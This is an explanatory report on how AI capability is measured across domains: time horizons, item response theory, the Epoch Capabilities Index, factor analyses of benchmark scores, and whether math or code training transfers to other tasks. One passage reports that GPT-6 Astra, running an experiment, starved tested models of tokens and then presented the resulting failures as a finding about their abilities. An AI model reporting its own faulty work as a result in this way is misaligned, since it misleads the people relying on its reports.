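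*How to game the METR plot* also argues that horizons may add little to ordinary accuracy, since overall scores and a fixed slope are enough to reproduce the exponential trend. A METR employee replied that several other curves also reproduce it, and attributed the trend to task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores rise at a steady rate. Overall scores can give approximate horizons, which helps in comparing domains because many benchmarks publish nothing else. When METR tried this on its own suite, the horizons were usually within 25% of those from the full method.

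The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such errors are more likely in comparisons across domains, because METR timed contractors on most of its software tasks but used the lengths of demonstrations for OSWorld and estimated how test-takers should divide their time for a mathematics exam. Two errors of that size in opposite directions would make equal horizons appear to differ by a factor of about five, but not by a factor of 40 to 100.

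An assumed slope can do more damage, especially when a score is high. Suppose a model completes 90% of a set of ten-minute tasks:

| Slope | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 27 hours |
| 0.6 | about 2 hours |
| 1.2 | about 36 minutes |

METR found that assuming a slope of 0.6 for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, made o4-mini's horizon look far longer than it was, because the true slope is much steeper. The slope hardly matters near a score of 50%, so the 2025 estimate for OSWorld was less prone to this error than an estimate from a nearly saturated benchmark would be.

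In some domains, length barely predicts difficulty, so a horizon has little meaning. A question about a long film, for example, may need no more steps than one about a short clip. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, and extrapolating from those scores would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25. It could not apply this test to a benchmark with only an overall score, and it listed task-level results for OSWorld and WebArena among the data it still wanted.

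### From human time to item response theory

Item response theory, which exam designers use, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same set of results. In its simplest form,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that METR's method is a version of this in which the logarithm of human time determines the difficulty.

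They also tested that assumption by estimating the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. The gap METR found in 2025 between computer use and software included most of the 2-to-30-minute range. If web tasks follow the same pattern, the difference in ability was smaller than "40 to 100 times" suggests.

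### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't use human times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind it, which treats whole benchmarks much as an exam designer treats questions. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

No model has taken every benchmark, but models that took several of them connect the rest. Here is a made-up example:

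| | Coding benchmark | Mathematics benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – |
| Model B | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | – | 50% |

For simplicity, let both slopes be 1 and set the difficulty of the coding benchmark to 0. Model A scored 50% on it, so its capability is also 0. Model B scored 73%, so its capability is ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1. Model B scored only 27% in mathematics, so the difficulty of that benchmark must be one unit above Model B's capability, at 2. Model C scored 50% in mathematics, so its capability is also 2. Models A and C took different tests, but they can be compared because Model B took both, and Model C is two units above Model A even though each scored 50%.

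The real calculation estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. Scores near 0% or 100% add little to the estimates, because models with a wide range of capabilities would get them. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Because all the values are estimated together, a new result can slightly change a model's index even if nobody has retested that model.

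Developers may publish only their most flattering results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. A model that has trained heavily for one domain is harder to correct for. If Model B were a coding specialist, the mathematics benchmark would look harder than it is, and Model C would be rated too highly. The method assumes that one capability determines both scores, so a single index can't be used to prove that coding and mathematics share an ability.

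Epoch AI's mathematics and software versions of the ECI each use only benchmarks from that domain. To receive a score on either version, a model must have normalized scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of its benchmarks. A cybersecurity version also includes benchmarks that are not part of the general index. Epoch AI puts all the versions on the same scale as the general ECI, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

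This shared scale shows where a model is strong compared with other models, but not whether AI in general is better at mathematics than at software. If every model became much better at mathematics, the rescaling would remove much of the improvement from the scores. A time horizon could still show it, because it measures tasks by how long they take people, and those times would stay the same.

Equal steps on the scale may also not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a small step in a score can be a large step in capability. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other quantities needn't rise in proportion. When the index was launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a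 doubling of METR's time horizon.

A high index score doesn't imply any particular level of human ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models at the top of the ECI on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with companies' own estimates for their internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimate and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would shorten the companies' horizons, and converting one index to another adds error. But the tasks also differ. METR's are self-contained and clearly specified, and METR compares models with people who are new to a project, while employees' everyday tasks often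 depend on knowledge that the model doesn't have.

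## Do the same models lead in every domain?

Strong models tend to be strong in every domain, but different models lead in different domains. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that one capability underlies a model's scores in every domain, but that capability alone would put the same model first in coding, mathematics and web tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

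### Correlation and factors in a small example

Suppose three companies each released one model in 2024 and another in 2026. Company X concentrates on coding, Y on mathematics and Z on web tasks. These are their made-up scores:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, 2024 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Y, 2024 | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Z, 2024 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| X, 2026 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
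| Y, 2026 | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Z, 2026 | 60% | 70% | 80% |

A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n models, with d the difference between a model's places in the two orders,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

In each year, X's model ranks two places lower in mathematics than in coding, and the other two models each rank one place higher. The squared differences in rank add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/210 ≈ 0.66. The correlation is the same for the other two pairs of benchmarks.

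Factor analysis looks for a few underlying scores that could reproduce the whole table. With one factor, each model m has a general score G, and each benchmark b has a loading λ, which is how strongly results on it depend on G:

score(m, b) = λ_b × G_m + remainder(m, b)

A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If every pair of p benchmarks has the same correlation r, this sum, called the first component, accounts for (1 + (p − 1) × r) / p of the variation. In the example, that is (1 + 2 × 0.66) / 3, or 77%. Factor analysis excludes variation specific to one benchmark, so its percentages are of the variation that benchmarks share, called "common variance".

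Each company leads in its own domain and comes second or third in the others. Among the 2024 models alone, every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of −0.5, and the same is true of the 2026 models. The correlation across both years is positive only because the newer models beat the older ones at everything, so the component with 77% of the variation is weaker evidence of a single shared ability than it looks.

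### How well real benchmarks agree

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (One passage of its write-up swaps these two figures, but Epoch AI also says agreement is nearly as high across categories as within them, which fits only the order given here.) A model's rank on a mathematics test is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank on a coding test.

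Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, though, and how closely two benchmarks agree depends heavily on the range of models compared. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Agreement is less assured when a benchmark covers only recent models. Web tasks also have no category of their own, so the medians are weak evidence about browser agents in particular.

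For web agents, even a low correlation would be hard to interpret, because unreliable rankings hide real agreement:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one ranking × reliability of the other)

Hardy and colleagues put the reliability of model rankings at 0.148 on Online Mind2Web and 0.84 on the most reliable of their nine benchmarks. Even if exactly the same ability determined both rankings, the expected correlation between them would be only about 0.35.

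In a separate component analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component accounts for about half the variation in the scores behind the index. Every benchmark has a positive weight in that component, and the weights are similar: 0.29 for Aider Polyglot's programming exercises, 0.28 for a mock mathematics competition and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. The share isn't directly comparable with the correlations above, because the analysis used a different set of benchmarks and estimated missing scores from those of similar models.

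### Allowing for release date

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined how much of the general factor is just newer models beating older ones. The study used Artificial Analysis' leaderboard as of 6 July 2026, which had enough scores for 421 configurations (a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting). The main findings rest on only the 96 configurations that had results on all 12 benchmarks.

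The benchmarks agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. To decide how many components to take seriously, Zhu compared them with components from random data of the same size. The first accounted for 79.4% of the variation, far above the 15% or so that chance could plausibly produce. The second accounted for about 8%, which is less than the 13% that chance could produce. By this rule there is one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first had 74.5% of the common variance. (If Zhu had extracted only one, its share would have been 100% by definition.)

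Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on that first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the part of each benchmark score that release date predicted and repeated the analysis. In the made-up table, subtracting each year's average would leave only negative correlations and no general factor. On the real leaderboard, one factor still stood out, although its share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

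The size of that fall is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, and the fall was 24 points when the analysis used one entry per model instead of one per configuration. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because training has improved.

Among models released at the same time, those that do well in one domain therefore still tend to do well in the others. One reason may be that a company's small, cheap model is worse than its flagship at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in an older leaderboard largely reflected model size. According to Zhu, the average correlation on that leaderboard fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once Kearns controlled for size. Developers now rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, but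 Zhu could control for training compute in 58 cases. Doing so did not weaken the general factor any further than controlling for release date alone had.

Zhu also tested whether a single number is enough to predict how a model will do on a benchmark it hasn't taken. For each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work, Zhu hid the scores and predicted them from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of those 11 explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 80.8%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it grew when Zhu used four or five factors.

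Three factors predicted better than the plain average with both linear methods, which add up weighted scores, but worse with two methods based on decision trees. The linear result is probably the better guide, because the tree methods made larger errors to begin with and 96 cases are few for such flexible methods. Even in the linear result, the three factors explain less than 4 percentage points more of the variation than a single average does.

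In Zhu's three-factor analysis, the benchmarks didn't group neatly by subject. Two sets of terminal tasks grouped with GDPval, a test of professional work, while SciCode, a test of scientific programming, grouped mainly with GPQA's science questions. A general knowledge test grouped with the agentic benchmarks. These groupings are tentative because Zhu's own rule for choosing the number of factors supported only one, but they suggest that "coding" may be too broad to count as one domain. None of the 12 benchmarks focuses on mathematics or websites, so the study can't show how closely results in either area match results on the rest.

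### The Claude pattern

Epoch AI's analysis also found a second component, barely larger than chance would produce. Its weights are positive for The Agent Company's simulated office work, two tests of operating a desktop computer and a factory-building game, and negative for two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. If two models have the same general score, the one that scores higher on this component does better at agentic work and worse at images and very hard mathematics.

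The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI models. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, so one would expect its models to be relatively weak in advanced mathematics if such training has only limited benefits elsewhere.

Later models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' domain scores with their general index. In most generations, the models did better at software and worse at mathematics than the index would predict. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general index. Anthropic may have trained them on more mathematics, or their general improvement may have extended to mathematics.

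Recent OpenAI models, by contrast, are relatively weak in software. GPT-6 Astra had a general index of 166, and its index was 4 points higher in mathematics and 2 points lower in software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. The model came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

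A single gap of 2 or 3 points on the index is weak evidence because revisions alone can be that large. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a general index of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166. A lean toward one domain is more convincing if it recurs over several generations of one company's models.

### Short tests and agent work

Developers want to know early in training whether a model will make a good agent. Base models, which haven't yet learned to follow instructions, can't do agent tasks, so developers test them with short questions instead. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared base models' scores on MMLU (knowledge), EvalPlus (coding) and GSM8K (mathematics) with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing. All three correlated only weakly with SWE-bench Verified. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU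 differed by up to 30 points on it.

The six models' MMLU scores are almost the same, so they could hardly have predicted that difference. The poor result for EvalPlus is more surprising because it also tests programming, but writing one short function takes far less planning than finding a fault in a repository and involves no feedback from the environment.

Qin and colleagues then made new questions out of successful trajectories. The base model sees the first part of an agent's work and has to either choose the next step of the plan or write the next command. Scores on these questions correlated much more strongly with bug fixing on SWE-bench Verified than scores on an ordinary programming test did. This was true of the software questions, some of which came from the closely related SWE-bench Lite, and also of the questions about searching and reading web pages.

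That could mean web research and bug fixing depend on the same ability to plan and respond to feedback. But a developer who adds agent trajectories to a model's early training will probably include both kinds of work. Qin and colleagues point to training data as the main reason similar-sized models differ so much. For instance, GLM-4.5-Air beat Llama 4 Scout by about 20% on the software questions and 19% on the research questions.

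### Equal on the index, unequal at work

Two models with nearly the same score on a capability index can produce work of very different quality. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both met 65% of an employee's requirements. Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that calls for judgment. In one experiment GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of their runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

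Most benchmarks cover work that is easy to grade, so an index built from them can miss an ability that matters mainly in other work. That would explain why two models are level on the index but 17 points apart on Epoch AI's tasks. Chance could also contribute to the gap. The October round had only 11 tasks, and if the November round was a similar size, two or three tasks could account for much of the difference.

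### One ability, or many trained at once

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would both produce a general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers train for all of them at once because customers want them all.

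The strongest argument for one underlying ability comes from the history of language models. Models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook specialized systems at one language task after another. If skills still transfer this way, good models should also do well on tests that developers had no reason to prepare for.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Scores on the tests correlated positively with scores on standard benchmarks, and the benchmarks themselves shared a general factor across 156 models. But performance sometimes depended on the format. In one setting of a game where the model finds tokens hidden in boxes, GPT-5 scored 0.631 with the image alone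 and 0.989 when it also got a text description.

One argument for many separate abilities is that developers spend heavily on specialized data and on training environments that imitate particular industries, which would be odd if coding skill spread to those industries by itself. The Claude and OpenAI patterns also follow the companies' priorities. AI has produced extreme specialists before, such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players but could do nothing else. None of this is conclusive, because developers might buy specialized data and still get large benefits in other domains, and a model could have one strong general ability along with some specialization.

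The general factor may also have weakened. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component of four benchmarks accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. That would fit growing specialization, but the 64% figure comes from only four models.

More correlations of the same kind wouldn't show whether G in the one-factor equation is a single ability or just the resources that the developer put into training for every benchmark, because the correlations would be the same in both cases.

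A third possibility is that benchmark scores could correlate without any general ability, an idea Krakauer traces to a 1916 theory of human intelligence. Suppose models vary independently in 100 small skills, and each benchmark draws equally on a random 70 of them. Two benchmarks will share about 49 skills, so their correlation will be about 49/70, or 0.7, which is close to the median that Epoch AI found.

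The three explanations lead to different predictions about a model trained on coding alone. If a single ability underlies performance in every domain, the model should also get better at booking flights. If the abilities are separate, it shouldn't. If coding and booking flights share some smaller skills, the model should get better at booking only to the extent that training strengthened those shared skills.

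## Does training on mathematics or code improve other abilities?

Most experiments that train a model in one domain and test it in others use problems with a single checkable answer, such as competition mathematics. The model writes a solution without acting in an environment. Training on mathematics often raises scores in other domains, but the gains depend heavily on the training method and the starting model, and some probably come from the model learning to write answers in the format the grader requires.

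### Models trained on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared over 20 open reasoning models with the models they had started from. They used four benchmarks in each of three groups: mathematics, other reasoning (programming, planning, science and medicine), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each group they averaged the relative gain over the benchmarks and divided it by the gain in mathematics:

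gain = average of (new score − old score) / old score

transferability index = 100 × gain in the group / gain in mathematics

A model that improves by 50% in mathematics and by 10% in another group of tasks has an index of 20 for that group. If a model improves in mathematics, a negative index means it got worse at the other tasks.

Huan and colleagues conclude that most of the models failed to transfer their gains, but 14 of the 15 models they list had a positive index for other reasoning. The losses were mainly on non-reasoning tasks, where all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning got worse and five of the six trained with reinforcement learning improved. The training method may not be the only cause of this difference. All six reinforcement learning models started as base models, while seven of the other nine started from versions that already followed instructions and so had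 more ability to lose.

### The same problems, taught in two ways

For a cleaner comparison, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate correct solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B, and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

| | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
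|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The two copies ended up about equally good at competition mathematics. But the copy trained with reinforcement learning gained 11 points in programming, while the one trained with supervised fine-tuning lost 8.

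Most of the gain of over 50 points that Huan and colleagues reported on the planning benchmark ACPBench probably comes from how they ran the test. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same untrained model. ACPBench also uses multiple-choice questions about plans, so the model never has to carry one out.

ACPBench also dominates the index, because its low starting score makes the relative gain very large. For other reasoning, Huan and colleagues report an index of 79.6 for reinforcement learning and 68.6 for supervised fine-tuning, but the published scores give about 84 and 86, or about 15 and 0 without ACPBench. The index is also unreliable when mathematics hardly improves. A third copy, which imitated short answers without extended reasoning, has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, mainly because its gain in mathematics was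 small.

Some of the "forgetting" is also doubtful. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% has probably stopped answering in the expected format, and may still judge the answers as well as before. The drop on IFEval is harder to dismiss because it directly tests instruction following.

### How far each method moves the model

One explanation for the difference is that reinforcement learning changes the model less than supervised fine-tuning does. Huan and colleagues measured the change with KL divergence, which is 0 if two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as those probabilities move apart. On mathematics problems, the divergence from the original model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after supervised fine-tuning on short answers. On instruction-following prompts, it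 was 0.019 and 0.283, respectively.

In a resignation email written by a fine-tuned copy, 158 tokens ranked differently than in the original model's ranking. Many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematics solution. In the email written by the reinforcement learning copy, only 14 tokens ranked differently.

The size of the change can't fully explain the difference in scores. On non-reasoning tasks, the models' internal activations had moved about as far after reinforcement learning (36.9 on Huan and colleagues' scale) as after supervised fine-tuning on full reasoning (38.2), but the average score was 53.2% after reinforcement learning and 21.1% after fine-tuning. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also 50 times as large for supervised fine-tuning.

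Whose text the model learns from seems to matter most. Training is "on-policy" if the model learns from its own current answers, as in reinforcement learning, and "off-policy" if it learns from someone else's. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies on-policy training as the key to transfer, whether the training signal is a reward or a set of examples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports this by comparing several versions of supervised fine-tuning. A model that imitated answers it had written before training began forgot a great deal. Collecting new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting.

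*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains this with the two directions of KL divergence. Let P be the target distribution of answers and Q the model's own:

supervised fine-tuning: KL(P‖Q) = average over answers from P of [log P − log Q]

reinforcement learning: KL(Q‖P) = average over answers from Q of [log Q − log P]

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on a teacher's answers, so the model has to make all of the teacher's text more likely, including phrases it would rarely produce. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so it mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives. This difference can explain why a model forgets less with reinforcement learning, but not why training on mathematics would make it better at programming.

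Supervised fine-tuning may also need to run longer before it improves other abilities. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), scores outside the training domain fell at first, then rose above the starting model's. Data quality also mattered, but the subject of the data mattered less, since long worked examples from a simple arithmetic game improved scores in many domains. Huan and colleagues stopped after one and a half passes through their data, which may have been too early.

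### Qwen and Gemma move in opposite directions

Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly the same mathematics problems and two starting models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. These are some of the scores before and after reinforcement learning:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
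| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% | 23.6% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| GPQA | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| ACPBench | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| ToolUse (writing tool calls) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| IFEval | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Gemma on four, though some of the changes were tiny. On eight of the 14, one model improved and the other got worse. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore doesn't reliably improve or preserve other abilities.

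Something other than the model family may explain why Gemma and Qwen differed. Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen hadn't, so Qwen could still improve by learning how to present an answer. Gemma also gained less than 5 points on every mathematics test, so it had little improvement to carry over to other tasks.

Qwen's loss in tool use shows how a habit can hurt performance. One task asked for facts about axolotls, and the untrained model wrote one correct call. After mathematics training, the model wrote the same call, but then made up the tool's reply and called the tool again, so the grader failed it. The model still chose the right tool. In an agent, a harness that stopped the model after its first call might hide the fault.

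After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma did worse on all 14 benchmarks and Qwen on 10. Both were trained to imitate Qwen3-32B's solutions, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that these suited a smaller Qwen better than they suited Gemma. They didn't test this with a Gemma teacher.

Results also vary a lot between single training runs. Huan and colleagues' model scored 55.7% on AIME 2024 after 140 steps of reinforcement learning, while the model in this study started from the same base model and scored 33.1% after 200 steps. Most of the transfer effects in either study are smaller than this unexplained gap of 22.6 percentage points.

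### Shared strategies

Cheng, Huang and colleagues' own explanation is that training changes which strategies a model prefers. In their mathematical model, an answer has two stages: the model picks a strategy, then carries it out. Let π₀ be the untrained model's probabilities, S the strategies that training favors for a new problem, and M the strategies that work on it. If training runs to its limit,

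chance of picking a working strategy = π₀(S and M) / π₀(S)

Suppose an untrained model uses a formula 50% of the time, searches through cases 30% of the time and works backwards 20% of the time. Training then eliminates working backwards and keeps the other two strategies in the same ratio. On a new problem that only a search can solve, the chance of picking the right strategy rises from 30% to 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%. On a problem that only working backwards can solve, it falls from 20% to 0. The same training therefore helps on one task and hurts on another, and it can improve one model but worsen another that started with a different mix of strategies.

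Qwen's answers partly fit this account. Over 240 questions with 16 answers each, it used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before mathematics training and 2.66 after. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Those strategies weren't necessarily new to the model, because a strategy it uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

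Training can also suppress a strategy the model needs. One CodeContests problem calls for an efficient method, such as sorting the numbers first. Before training on mathematics and code, the model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on both, it failed every time because all its programs were too slow.

### Which domains gain from other data

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied more training domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Their data set, Guru, covers six: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then tested each model on all six.

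The model's performance in mathematics, code and science improved when it trained on other domains. Its performance on logic, simulation and tables improved much less unless it trained on them directly. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores on easy benchmarks more than on hard ones.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the base models saw a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any reasoning training brings out that knowledge. They cite findings that even random or wrong rewards can improve Qwen's mathematics, with a much weaker effect in other model families. If they are right, a model may improve at mathematics after training on code without having learned any mathematics from the code. But they inferred the pretraining exposure rather than measuring it. The domains that gained little also included some of the hardest tasks, such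 as the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, so difficulty could also explain the small gains.

A model trained on all six domains together did about as well in each domain as a model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. The mixed run used 18,000 problems, but still only 3,000 from each domain, so the domains don't seem to have interfered much with each other.

In one test, training on harder problems reduced transfer from mathematics to coding. After 200 steps on difficult mathematics problems, a model scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024 than one trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

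### Between code and mathematics

Training on code can improve mathematics when both are part of reinforcement learning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics training and kept the number of steps the same. The score on CodeContests rose from 23.6% to 30.2%, and on AIME 2024 from 33.1% to 46.2%. Scores for tool use and instruction following, which mathematics training alone had already lowered, fell further, to 20.6% and 56.7%.

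The findings for pretraining are different. Earlier studies had found that code improves a model's general reasoning and works well at about a quarter of the training text. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this by training models from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, with and without standalone programs. Both versions included text that mixes code with explanations, and the version without programs used more of every other kind of text to keep the total the same.

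Including programs in the training data improved programming, as expected, but lowered mathematics scores by an average of 14%. Scores on school word problems hardly changed, while scores fell by 23% on MATH and by 47% on olympiad problems. These appear to be relative changes, not percentage points. However, the model trained without programs had also seen more mathematics, so the test shows only that programs were less useful for mathematics than the text that replaced them, not that they do harm.

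Zhao and colleagues think the earlier studies were measuring the benefit of explicit, step-by-step text, because some had counted web markup and documents as code. To check, they trained a classifier to recognize code, then used it to find mathematics texts with a similarly orderly layout. When these texts replaced part of the ordinary mathematics data, mathematics scores rose by 17.6% on average and programming scores changed by about 1%. The selected texts were about five times as long as ordinary ones, so longer worked solutions could account for some of the benefit.

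Training on mathematics data affected coding tasks differently. It raised scores by 37% on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, but lowered them by 17% on CruxEval, which tests the ability to predict what a program will do. This may be because competitive programming often depends on a mathematical idea, whereas tracing a program depends on following it exactly.

### From mathematics and games to household and shopping tasks

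In all of these tests, the model gives a single final answer. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, tested whether such training also helps an agent that has to act. They trained three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. One practiced only mathematics, while the other two also played Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. One of these two was rewarded only for winning. The other was rewarded for each move, with a solver giving +1 for a move it would have chosen, 0 for any other legal move and −1 for an illegal one.

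None of the copies had practiced in the two test environments, the ALFWorld household and the WebShop store:

| | ALFWorld, success | WebShop, partial credit | WebShop, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.3% | 8.3 | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | 11.6% | 21.8 | 0.5% |
| Mathematics and games, reward for winning | 11.0% | 32.8 | 0.6% |
| Mathematics and games, reward for each move | 16.1% | 42.0 | 1.3% |

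Training on mathematics alone accounts for most of the gain on household tasks. Adding games that rewarded only winning produced no further gain on these tasks, while rewarding each move added about 4.5 points. On shopping tasks, the agents made more progress towards the right purchase but almost never met the whole request. They did not improve at handling customers' requests to change a booking.

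Part of the gain may again come from answering in a valid form. Before training, the model scored 7.0% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. After mathematics training it scored 35.5%, so it must have learned to give usable answers. An agent in ALFWorld also needs to write its actions in a valid form. But better form can't easily explain why rewards for each move worked better than rewards for winning, since both copies of the model had the same kinds of practice. That difference is better evidence for a habit of choosing each step carefully that is shared across tasks, although it comes from one training run per method.

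A related test on customer service gave a weaker result. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench, using a larger model's actions as the standard for each step. On unfamiliar telecom support tasks, the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 20.2% to 22.5%, but the share of tasks solved in all three attempts (pass^3) fell from 7.0% to 4.4%.

### From small open models to the largest

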